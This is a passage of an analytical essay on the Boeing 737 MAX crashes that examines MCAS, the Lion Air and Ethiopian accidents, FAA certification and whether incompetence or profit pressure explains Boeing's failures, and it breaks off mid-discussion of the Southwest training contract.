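# Incompetence or profit: explaining corporate safety failures through the Boeing 737 MAX

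## The two crashes, the approval of the aircraft, and the two explanations

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet that entered airline service in May 2017, the fourth generation of a design from the 1960s. On 29 October 2018, a nearly new MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, dived into farmland south-east of Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. Authorities around the world then grounded the aircraft, for more than a year and a half in the United States.

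Investigators agree that on both flights one false sensor reading activated a piece of software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. People still disagree about why Boeing, one of the world's most experienced aircraft makers, built and sold an aircraft that could do this. Some think Boeing made a mistake it lacked the knowledge or organisation to catch, while others think it had a financial incentive not to catch it.

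### Why Boeing added MCAS

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle A320 with new engines that improved fuel efficiency by 15 percent. According to *Boeing 737 MAX*, by the Stanford business scholars Larcker and Tayan, Boeing could respond by designing a new aircraft, which takes five to nine years to develop and certify, or by modifying the 737, which takes three to five. American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, said it would buy hundreds of A320neos unless Boeing could offer something comparable. In August 2011 Boeing announced a 737 with bigger engines.

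The 737 sits low to the ground, so the MAX's bigger engines would not fit under the wing in the old position. Longer landing gear would have solved that, but the gear attaches to the wings and folds into the fuselage, so Boeing would have had to redesign both. Boeing mounted the engines further forward instead.

This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air too steeply. US rules do not allow the control column to grow lighter in the pilot's hands as a stall approaches. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, says Boeing's early tests and analysis showed that the new engines and their housings would probably prevent the aircraft from meeting this requirement. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes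 and added MCAS.

KNKT describes MCAS as a function that corrected the feel of the controls in a part of the flight envelope that airline pilots rarely enter. This is narrower than calling it a stall-prevention system, as Larcker and Tayan and many others do, and probably closer to how its designers thought of it. According to KNKT, the MAX needed MCAS both to meet the handling rules and to fly so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch between them without simulator training. The system therefore had both a regulatory and a commercial purpose from the start.

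### How one false reading set it off repeatedly

The stabilizer is a small horizontal wing on a jet's tail. On the 737 the whole surface pivots through about 17 degrees, and its position determines whether the nose tends to rise or fall. Pilots "trim" the aircraft by moving the stabilizer until they no longer have to push or pull on the column. An electric motor moves it in response to thumb switches on the control wheel or commands from automatic systems. A cockpit scale shows the position in units of one degree, with zero at full nose-down.

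MCAS could act only with the autopilot off and the flaps (the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing) fully retracted. If the angle-of-attack reading then rose above a threshold, MCAS ran the stabilizer motor to push the nose down. Once the angle fell again, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its previous position, so in a real near-stall it would push the nose down only once.

A false reading broke this cycle. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that sensor failed high, its reading stayed high when the nose dropped, so MCAS never made the return movement. The pilot could stop MCAS with the thumb switches and trim the nose back up, but this also reset the system. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. KNKT traces this to an assumption that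 pilots would trim fully back to neutral each time. If a pilot reversed less trim than MCAS had applied, the nose-down trim increased with each activation.

Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, this cut off any nose-down trim, but MCAS had to work when a pilot might be pulling back, so Boeing suspended that protection while MCAS was active. The remaining defence was a pair of cutout switches behind the thrust levers, which remove power from the trim motor and leave the crew to turn the stabilizer with a hand wheel.

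In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees each time it activated. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was approved, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. From an ordinary climb setting of around five units, two activations at the new limit would use up nearly all the nose-down travel if the pilot did not counter them.

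In its response to the Indonesian report, Boeing described fixes that closely match these weak points. It said the new software acts only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and is limited so that pilots can overcome it with the control column.

### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

From 26 October 2018, the speed and altitude displays on the captain's side of the Lion Air aircraft failed repeatedly. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high. The installation procedure included a test, which detected the fault when Boeing and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later tried it on a deliberately misaligned sensor. The engineer said the sensor had passed this test in Denpasar and supplied photographs of the test, but KNKT established that the photographs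 showed a different aircraft.

That night the aircraft flew to Jakarta. As it left the ground, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column to warn of a stall, started. The captain handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. Then the nose began to drop. The first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold back, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that they were diving. The captain moved the trim switches to cutout, and the aircraft became manageable. He later switched the trim back on, felt the nose pitch down again, and returned the switches to cutout for the rest of the flight. The crew flew on to Jakarta, a trip of about an hour and a half, trimming by hand with the stick shaker still running. KNKT calls the decision to continue "highly unusual".

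This crew had responded correctly without knowing the cause, since neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. In the log, the captain recorded two instrument disagreements and a warning light but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines that feed the speed and altitude instruments, judged the fault solved and released the aircraft. The MAX should have displayed a warning that its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional indicator that Lion Air had not bought. KNKT thinks the crew would most likely have logged such a warning, and that the repair procedure for it would have led engineers to the sensor.

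Flight 610 took off from Jakarta the next morning, with the stick shaker running from the moment the nose wheel lifted. Two minutes later the flaps fully retracted, and automatic trim ran nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again. At 06:25 local time they were retracted once more, and MCAS activated about twenty times over the next five minutes or so. Each time the captain trimmed the nose back up, and he kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile the first officer searched the handbook for the checklist on unreliable airspeed and read it aloud between calls from air traffic control. It was the wrong checklist for the problem, and nothing in the recording suggests that either pilot identified a runaway stabilizer.

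Just before 06:31 the captain asked the first officer to take over, but did not mention that he had been trimming almost continuously. The first officer countered MCAS with shorter bursts of trim, often a second or two, where the captain had typically used about six. The stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 3.4, then 1.3, then 0.3. By then the first officer was pulling on the control column with more than 90 pounds of force, and the aircraft was falling at over 10,000 feet a minute. The recording ended about a minute after the handover.

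### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Eight days after that crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive the next day. *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters*, an MIT teaching case (Sterman and Quinn, 2023), reports that the bulletin warned that false angle-of-attack data could cause the nose to pitch down repeatedly and gave pilots further instructions. Boeing also began redesigning MCAS but had not finished by March 2019.

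*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the EAIB, gives the most detailed account of the second crash. Seconds after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started. He tried three times to engage the autopilot, and on the third attempt it held for 32 seconds. Then it disconnected, the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS ran for nine seconds, moving the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1.

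The captain, pulling with about 90 pounds of force, trimmed back for only two seconds. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and this time he held the trim switch for nine seconds. The first officer, who had 361 hours of flying experience, suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. A third MCAS command had no effect.

The crew had now done what saved the earlier Lion Air flight, but with the stabilizer at 2.3 units, still well nose-down, and the aircraft flying at 332 knots. The engines remained at about take-off thrust, so the speed climbed past the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. Both pilots pulled hard on their control columns. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. After about two and a half minutes, the crew evidently switched the electric trim back on, and the flight recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds after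 the second input, MCAS activated again. Within seconds, the nose had dropped to nearly eight degrees below the horizon. The aircraft was flying at about 500 knots when the recording stopped, six minutes after the start of the take-off run.

How much the pilots contributed remains in dispute. EAIB blamed the aircraft. *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (AviationPros, 2023) reports that the NTSB and its French counterpart objected that crew error was also a critical factor, though neither denied Boeing's role. KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), KNKT's position was that Boeing was the catalyst but the disaster needed the other factors as well. The objections have some force, because the engines on the Ethiopian flight stayed at high thrust and the Lion Air mechanics and crews missed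 several chances to prevent the crash. But an aircraft maker has to plan for hurried mechanics and overloaded pilots, and their errors don't explain why Boeing left so little room for them.

### How Boeing got the aircraft approved

Before an airline can fly a new design, the regulator has to issue a type certificate, its approval of the design as a whole. The FAA issued one for the original 737 in December 1967. A manufacturer that changes an existing design can ask for an amended certificate instead of a new one. Broadly, the parts of the aircraft that the change significantly affects must meet current rules, while the rest can rely on earlier approvals, some based on rules and test results that are decades old. The MAX was the twelfth such derivative of the 737. Boeing first applied in January 2012, and its paperwork listed 201 modifications to the previous model. The FAA issued the amended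 certificate on 8 March 2017.

For each system that matters to safety, the manufacturer has to ask what would happen if it failed. Engineers put the answer in a severity class, and the class decides how unlikely the failure must be:

- A "minor" failure slightly reduces safety margins.
- A "major" one reduces them significantly, or adds significantly to the crew's workload.
- A "hazardous" one burdens the crew so heavily that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately.
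- A "catastrophic" one prevents the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, and its likelihood must be one in a billion or less.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" after simulator tests with pilots in 2012, and kept that rating in 2016 after raising the limit on stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees. The tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not a failed sensor, so the pilots faced no stick shaker or conflicting instruments while they dealt with the falling nose. Boeing also assumed that a crew would readily recognise the problem and act on it at once. It used this assumption for all its models and considered it consistent with FAA guidance.

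Boeing's own employees did part of the checking. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to the companies it regulates, because the agency does not have the staff to examine everything. Since 2009 Boeing has been authorised to select employees who can find, on the FAA's behalf, that a design complies with the rules. KNKT cites a 2011 audit in which the US transport department's inspector general found that employees in this role at one manufacturer had made about 90 percent of the compliance decisions on a new aircraft. FAA staff are supposed to make the decisions most critical to safety themselves, but they depend on the applicant for much of the information they need to identify those decisions.

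The FAA separately approves pilot training, deciding how much extra training pilots need to move from one version of an aircraft to the next on a scale from A to E. Level A requires only a written notice, and Level B a classroom or computer course. From Level C upward, pilots must train on a device such as a simulator or in the aircraft itself, which costs airlines far more. Boeing sought and received Level B approval for the MAX, so the captain of Ethiopian 302, who already flew the older 737, qualified on the MAX through a computer-based course in July 2018.

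Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argues that this is no defence, because if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the approval system itself is at fault.

### What the two explanations claim

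According to the **incompetence explanation**, the failure came from a lack of knowledge, skill, communication or organisation, and the people responsible did not see the danger. According to the **incentive explanation**, it came from rewards for saving money or time, whether people knowingly accepted the danger or only yielded to pressure.

The two explanations are compatible, because the incompetence explanation is mainly about what people knew and could do, while the incentive explanation is about what motivated them. Much of the argument over Boeing goes wrong because "they did it for profit" can mean at least three things, which amount to very different accusations.

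The profit explanation can mean that someone at Boeing believed MCAS was likely to kill people, weighed that against the cost of fixing it, and decided not to fix it. Scholars of regulation call a company that always reasons this way an amoral calculator. Proving the charge requires evidence that the people who made the decision understood and believed a warning, not just that one existed somewhere in the company's files.

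It can also mean a knowing breach of the rules by someone who underestimated the danger. An employee might tell the FAA less about MCAS than he knows, to protect the Level B rating, while feeling quite sure that no airline pilot will ever encounter the system in flight. He has deceived a regulator for commercial reasons and may have committed a crime, but he has not accepted that some passengers might die, just as a driver who speeds to make a delivery does not expect to hit anyone.

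The profit explanation can also mean that pressure shapes judgment without anyone noticing. In this case nobody lies, and nobody accepts a danger they can see. Engineers rate a failure as "major" and believe the rating is right. But they all know that a more severe rating would delay the project by months, so nobody looks for reasons why "major" might be wrong. To the people involved, this feels like ordinary professional judgment. An outsider could detect the pressure only if the errors kept favoring the choice that saved time or money.

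Incompetence can also be divided into individual and organisational kinds. Individuals are incompetent when they lack the skills their job requires. An organisation can be incompetent even if most of its members are good at their jobs, because what one person knows does not reach the person who needs it. Lion Air is a clear example. After landing, the captain of the flight from Denpasar filed an incomplete safety report. Because he filed it outside office hours, the safety department did not process it until the next working day, and the aircraft took off again early that morning. Under Lion Air's manual, a defect counted as repetitive once it had recurred twice in 30 days, but under its maintenance contractor's manual it had to recur three times. These arrangements could fail without any employee being incompetent. The parallel claim about Boeing would be that the people who enlarged MCAS,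 the people who rated its failures and the people who wrote the pilots' manuals each did reasonable work with incomplete information.

A knowing trade of safety for profit rules out incompetence as an explanation for the same person's decision, because that person saw the danger. A knowing breach of the rules does not rule it out, because an employee who misleads the regulator about a system he thinks is harmless is still mistaken about the risk. Unnoticed pressure is the easiest to combine with incompetence, because the pressure may keep people from learning what they need to know. A third position in the debate rests on that link. Incompetence can also be the whole explanation, if the same engineers would have made the same errors without a deadline or a rival.

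The words "the same person and the same decision" matter here because the MAX took more than five years to develop and certify, and different people often settled its sensors, manuals and schedule. One of them may have deceived the FAA while another made an honest mistake. The House committee found a mix of faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of openness by managers and weak oversight by the FAA. Anyone who claims that "Boeing knew" therefore has to specify who at Boeing knew, what they knew, and whether they were the ones deciding.

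## The case that Boeing was incompetent

In INFORMS's *The Boeing 737 MAX Crisis* (2019), a viewpoint article in the magazine *OR/MS Today*, the statistician Arnold Barnett accused Boeing of "a shocking combination of incompetence and deceit". In his view, Boeing rushed the MAX to market and suppressed information about how it differed from earlier 737s, and the aircraft predictably became less safe. This explanation leaves plenty of room for commercial pressure, but Barnett did not believe that anyone at the company had intentionally put profits before safety.

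Some of his evidence is that Boeing's reasoning seems too poor to have been part of a plan. Boeing let MCAS depend on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the FAA had received at least 216 reports of faults in such sensors since 2004. Boeing argued that the pilots were the backup because they could switch MCAS off, but it had not told them that MCAS existed.

Darryl Campbell made a gentler version of this argument in a May 2019 article for The Verge, which RealKM republished. After talking to a dozen pilots, engineers and other experts, he described many small human errors at every stage of design, approval and operation. One of the pilots wondered whether Boeing's engineers had understood how much power they had given MCAS, and the internal documents suggest that several had not.

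### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for a high-speed wind-up turn, a tightening turn that airline pilots hardly ever fly. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this version needed both a high angle of attack and a high G-force (the load that pushes people into their seats in a hard turn) to activate. A broken angle-of-attack sensor could not have set it off in ordinary flight.

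Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. An aircraft can approach a stall slowly without a hard turn, so the MCAS that Boeing delivered needed only the angle-of-attack reading to activate. It also had to move the stabilizer further, because slower air pushes less on the tail. Engineers presented the redesign at a leadership meeting in Everett, Washington, on 30 March 2016. Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved it.

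Boeing did little new safety analysis for this change, though critics often say it did none. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) records in a footnote that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator after the redesign and left its rating unchanged. But Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests looked at how pilots responded to an unwanted MCAS movement "regardless of underlying cause", so its testers had no reason to simulate a failed sensor.

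Engineers have a standard method for avoiding this, called failure modes and effects analysis. They suppose that each component in turn has failed and trace the consequences through the whole system. A thorough analysis of the angle-of-attack sensor would have shown Boeing that one broken vane could cause the stick shaker, false speed and altitude readings, and repeated nose-down trim at the same time. The NTSB found that the stabilizer safety assessment it reviewed left out the accompanying alerts.

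The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reached a similar view. The panel brought together specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities under Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. It found that safety assessments were not consistently updated as MCAS changed, and that nobody had adequately reviewed the assumptions behind the design or identified the extra workload for crews. In his covering letter, Hart asked whether poor communication had helped a "relatively benign system" become "a much more aggressive system" without anyone dealing with the consequences.

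Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which it derived from its 767 airliner. According to the House committee, the tanker's version takes data from at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation, has limited power, and switches off when the pilot pulls back on the stick. The MAX version had none of these protections when it entered service. FAA (2022) begins its list of the MAX's safety issues with three of these gaps: the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim.

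The tanker rules out the simplest version of the incompetence explanation, because it shows that some people at Boeing knew how to build such a system safely. The failure would have to be organisational, with knowledge in one part of the company not reaching another. That does happen in large companies, but the tanker is equally consistent with the MAX team knowing about the safer design and having reasons not to copy it.

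### The warnings that colleagues explained away

On 17 December 2015, three months before the redesign, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor, "or is there some checking that occurs?" The engineer was also an authorized representative, one of the Boeing employees who check compliance on the FAA's behalf.

The question returned after a test flight on 13 June 2016, when a pilot flying a low-speed manoeuvre found MCAS working against his attempts to trim. The same engineer looked at the flight data, noticed what he called the "ratchiness" of MCAS, and recommended entering it as a "squawk", Boeing's term for a problem that staff track until someone resolves it. The House committee published what followed over the next nine days:

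- On 15 June an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty. A colleague answered that "MCAS shuts down immediately".
- On 16 June another engineer asked whether the trim problem was a matter of safety or of certification. The answer came on 20 June. The colleague did not think it was safety, except that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS might end up "in a large mistrim".
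- On 22 June a review meeting settled the matter. Participants agreed on an "easy fix" for the trim problem. They also discussed a sensor that failed high, and concluded that other systems would be reacting to the failure too, that MCAS was "small in comparison", and that they did not need to redesign it.

The reply of 15 June is probably the best piece of evidence for incompetence in the record. It was false, since MCAS had no such protection, but the engineer who wrote it was answering a colleague in a private email and had no obvious reason to lie. He seems not to have known how the system worked. The reply of 20 June is stranger, because its author described almost exactly how both aircraft would crash and still didn't class it as a safety problem.

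The reasoning at the meeting was also flawed. Participants knew that a failed sensor would set off other warnings and took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but in the cockpit those warnings made MCAS harder to recognise. The phrase "small in comparison" also described the old MCAS better than the version Boeing had approved in March.

Boeing told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activation and judged that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that they had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. Boeing noted in a presentation that this reasoning appeared in an email summarising the June meeting and not in the formal certification records, so an outside reviewer would have had no record of it to check there.

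None of this rules out commercial pressure. The meeting's notes end with the conclusion that the changes were minimal, with "low collateral damage, therefore no additional flight testing", and flight tests take time and money. But these engineers asked the right questions openly and got confident wrong answers. Engineers hiding a known danger would be unlikely to write to each other like this.

### A chief engineer with no engineers

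In May 2020 committee staff interviewed Michael Teal, who ran engineering on the MAX from 2011 to 2017. He confirmed that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He also did not know about the 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react. Leverkuhn, his superior on the programme, had not known about the test either.

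Teal said he was responsible for the aircraft's requirements, design, testing and certification, yet no engineers reported to him. They reported to the heads of Boeing's functional departments. Structural engineers, for example, answered to the head of structures, and engine specialists to the head of propulsion. Teal said, "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me." The House committee thought this arrangement had weakened internal oversight and accountability.

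Each department could do its own part competently while Teal, the only person responsible for the whole aircraft, relied on what the departments chose to tell him. Different people could have known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly and that a pilot had been slow to respond to it, and evidently Teal knew none of these things.

His testimony needs some caution, because he had a reason to claim ignorance when congressional staff asked why he had approved a system that killed 346 people. In May 2013 he had emailed senior colleagues a list of open risks to the programme, including that a change "driven by the addition of MCAS" might affect the MAX's Level B training. If his account is accurate, the chief engineer knew that MCAS might affect training costs before he knew the basics of how it worked. This fits incompetence, but it also suggests that information about training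 costs reached senior staff at Boeing more readily than information about how the system worked.

### Untested assumptions and scattered information

The NTSB and the Joint Authorities panel also questioned Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing expected a crew to treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, a known fault in which the trim motor keeps running, and to respond within about four seconds. But Boeing had reasoned that crews would recognise a continuous movement, and MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts.

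MCAS misfired on three flights: the two that crashed and the Lion Air flight before the first crash. The NTSB found that on all three, the pilots responded differently from how Boeing had assumed they would. Even the crew that landed safely countered several activations before using the cutout switches.

The FAA guidance that let Boeing make these assumptions on all its models rested on little evidence. The Joint Authorities panel, quoted by the House committee, could not find any studies that supported the guidance on how quickly pilots recognise a fault and react. The NTSB notes that a 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry had called for better ways of checking such assumptions. This is good evidence of incompetence, because an error that a company makes on all its aircraft, and that its regulator shares, can't have come from the deadline or budget of one project. Money may still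 explain why Boeing and the FAA didn't correct the error in the following decade, but neither the NTSB nor the panel looked into that.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that information about MCAS was scattered. The certification documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and its description was spread over two certification plans. The FAA at first kept the right to approve the main safety analysis under each plan, but it delegated one approval to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, shortly before it approved the aircraft. None of the MAX project's 88 "issue papers", which deal with particular certification questions, was specifically about MCAS. The panel thought such a paper would probably have exposed the central danger, that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the hinged tail surface that pilots move with the control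 column.

According to Courthouse News, the transport department's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in test flights knew about the 2016 change, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. The panel added that the FAA office overseeing Boeing was short of specialists, and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX.

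The two senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee drew the mildest conclusion. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, they said that the FAA had followed its process and that the problem was assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. On this view, everyone followed rules that were out of date.

However, scattered information explains the FAA's ignorance better than Boeing's, because Boeing had all the information and partly chose how to share it. In 2013 some of its employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and training. The panel also reported signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. Both bodies were reviewing how the FAA certifies aircraft, so the fact that they didn't mention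 a profit motive is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

### The argument from self-harm

Many people find the profit explanation implausible for a simpler reason, which is that the crashes were terrible for Boeing's profits. Barnett calculated that by March 2019 a passenger on a MAX had faced a risk of death of about 1 in 300,000, more than 25 times the worldwide average for the previous decade. No manufacturer could hope to go on selling an aircraft with that record. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

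1. A design flaw that crashes airliners costs the manufacturer far more than it could save by leaving the flaw in.
2. Boeing wanted to make money and could work this out.
3. A competent company that wants to make money, and sees such a flaw, will therefore fix it.
4. Boeing did not fix it.
5. So Boeing either did not see the flaw or was not competent enough to act on what it saw.

Barnett comes close to this when he asks whether Boeing ever did a cost-benefit analysis of using three sensors, the number Airbus generally uses. He thinks it would be a calamity if Boeing never did one, and unnerving if it did and quickly decided that three sensors cost too much. Either way, he assumes that a careful analysis would have favoured safety.

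The argument depends on how likely a disaster looked beforehand. Suppose that leaving out a safeguard saves an amount G and adds a probability p of a crisis costing L. Leaving it out is profitable, on average, if p is below the break-even probability, G ÷ L.

Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. On 300 aircraft, a round number for illustration, avoiding the training would save Boeing $300 million. If the MAX crisis cost Boeing $20 billion, a little above the company's January 2020 estimate of about $18 billion, the break-even probability is $300 million ÷ $20 billion, or 1.5 percent. A company that cared only about money should have accepted the training if it thought that going without would raise the chance of such a crisis by more than 1.5 percentage points over the life of the aircraft.

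This counts against the crudest accusation, that Boeing's leaders thought a crash likely and kept quiet to save $300 million. That would have been absurd even for people with no conscience. But premise 3 is too strong, because a competent profit-seeker fixes only the flaws that seem likely enough to matter. Suppose a manager put the chance of a crash at one in a thousand. The expected loss would be $20 million, far less than the $300 million saved, so a calculating profit-seeker would take the risk. A low estimate would be enough to lead a competent manager to knowingly accept a small chance of killing hundreds of people.

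The result also depends on the safeguard. Simulator training would have affected other customers besides Southwest, so the true saving from avoiding it was probably larger and the break-even point higher. A saving of $2 billion would put that point at a 10 percent chance of disaster. A software check comparing the two sensors already on the aircraft should have been far cheaper. If it had cost $20 million, leaving it out would have made sense only if the chance of disaster was below 0.1 percent. The self-harm argument is therefore more persuasive about the single sensor than about training, unless people at Boeing feared that a more elaborate MCAS would lead to more training.

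Another problem with premise 2 is that particular managers made Boeing's decisions, and their gains and losses were not the same as the company's. A choice that is ruinous for the company can therefore be sensible for the person making it. Teal received a bonus in restricted Boeing shares after the MAX's first flight in January 2016, partly for helping to keep the programme on schedule. He left the programme in March 2017 and Leverkuhn left in April 2018, both before the first crash. The rewards for delivering an aircraft on time and on budget come within a few years, while the harm from a hidden flaw comes later, if at all, and falls mainly on passengers, shareholders, airlines and whoever is in charge by then.

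This reply shows only that a selfish and competent manager could have taken the risk, not that any manager did. Managers with restricted shares lose money if the share price falls before they can sell, and nobody wants to be known for an aircraft that crashed. If Teal told the truth, he did not think he was taking a risk. The self-harm argument makes it hard to believe that Boeing's leaders expected a crash and went ahead, but it is consistent with both an honest mistake and a gamble that looked safe.

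### Were the pilots and airlines the incompetent ones?

Some people accept that incompetence caused the crashes but say much of it lay outside Boeing. According to *Safety board*, a September 2019 Associated Press report by Koenig and Krisher, Boeing maintained that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The journalist and pilot William Langewiesche made the fullest case for this view that month in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 MAX?*, an article for *The New York Times Magazine*. He argued that poor airmanship had turned a manageable fault into two disasters, and that fast-growing airlines were putting badly prepared pilots in the cockpit.

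Lion Air's history gave him some support. Between its founding in 1999 and the crash of flight 610, its aircraft were in ten accidents that killed 25 people, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016. Ethiopian Airlines fits his argument less well, since experienced American pilots had praised its training. But the NTSB's objection that crew error was also a critical factor in the Ethiopian crash strengthens it. Some critics say the crew should have slowed the aircraft down. Barnett noted that other pilots thought this would itself have been very dangerous, and admitted he did not know enough to judge who was right.

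Two prominent pilots had already answered the general charge before Congress in June 2019. Dan Carey, president of the union that represents American Airlines pilots, called it presumptuous to claim that US-trained crews would have survived, and added that Boeing doesn't build separate aircraft for American pilots and everyone else. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, said pilots must be able to handle emergencies but manufacturers should first give them aircraft without "inadvertent traps". According to RealKM, he had also called the Ethiopian first officer's experience "absurdly low", so he was not simply defending his profession.

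Of the four pilots in the two crashes, only the Ethiopian first officer was inexperienced, with 207 hours on the 737. The House committee gives the Ethiopian captain more than 5,500 hours on 737s, the Lion Air captain more than 5,100 and the Lion Air first officer more than 4,200. The Lion Air crew who survived the previous day had help from an off-duty pilot in the spare seat, and Barnett thinks they were guessing when they tried the cutout switches. It is therefore risky to treat their success as what any competent crew would have achieved.

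When the NTSB published its 2019 recommendations, it said it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, but its criticism of Boeing did not depend on such an analysis. Boeing had based its rating of MCAS's danger on a prediction of how ordinary crews would behave. All three crews behaved differently, so the prediction was wrong even if they flew badly. Boeing also knew that Lion Air's pilots would be flying the aircraft, since the airline had ordered 201 of them in 2011 as part of what was then the largest order in Boeing's history. If pilots at fast-growing airlines were as weak as Langewiesche believed, Boeing had even less reason to make them its only protection against a broken sensor.

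## The case that Boeing put money before safety

In September 2020 Peter DeFazio, the Democratic chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, released his staff's final report on the MAX. In the committee's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), he described Boeing as "under pressure to compete with Airbus and deliver profits for Wall Street". Production pressure is the first of the report's five themes. The committee says it found several instances in which the wish to cut costs and stay on schedule endangered passengers.

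Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, published a blunter version of this argument. According to the article, the fault lay with people at Boeing, not the technology. In a series of decisions, they "put profits before safety", failed to think through the consequences, or didn't object loudly enough. Only the first charge is about incentives, and the second is about incompetence, so even in this account money is not the only cause.

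The journalist Peter Robison interviewed former Boeing engineers for Bloomberg in May 2019. His article, which the House committee quotes, attributed the MAX's failures to "an emphasis on speed, cost, and above all shareholder value". One former employee told him that performance reviews at Boeing focused on cost savings, not safety. Robison later extended his argument into a history of the company, *Flying Blind* (2021).

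These critics describe much the same chain of events. Airbus's success pushed Boeing to update the 737, Boeing promised airlines that the update would need no simulator training, and that promise then limited what engineers could put in the aircraft. The evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others.

### Why Boeing gave up on a new aircraft

In January 2011, a month after Airbus announced the A320neo, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, James Albaugh, told employees that he didn't expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737. He found it hard to make a business case for new engines, and thought a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade was probably a better choice. Boeing had been considering one since 2005 under the name Project Yellowstone.

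In spring 2011, the chief executive of American Airlines phoned his counterpart at Boeing, Jim McNerney, to warn him that American was ready to order from Airbus. On 20 July American ordered 260 Airbus jets, half of them A320neos. It also agreed to take 200 Boeing 737s, half of them with new engines, although Boeing had not yet formally decided to build that version. By the time Boeing did so in August, five airlines had committed to 496 aircraft. Airbus announced more than 1,200 A320neo orders that year, according to Larcker and Tayan.

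Updating the 737 was also much cheaper. The aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. The difference mattered to Boeing because its newest airliner, the 787, was losing money on every aircraft built. By January 2015 those losses had passed $26 billion.

This part of the argument is hard to dispute. Boeing changed its plan within months because a large customer was leaving, and there is no sign that its engineers had come to prefer the older design. But updating the 737 was not in itself a decision to build a dangerous aircraft. The A320neo was also an older aircraft with new engines, although Airbus had the advantage that its aircraft stood high enough off the ground to fit them.

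### The promise of no simulator training

In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest, the first US customer for the MAX, $1 million per aircraft if, for any reason, the airline's pilots could not fly the MAX and the previous 737 interchangeably. If the FAA required simulator training or more than ten hours of training of any kind, Boeing would also cover the cost beyond ten hours. Elsewhere the House committee describes the main term as a discount of at least $1 million if the FAA required simulators. In January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and $391 million.

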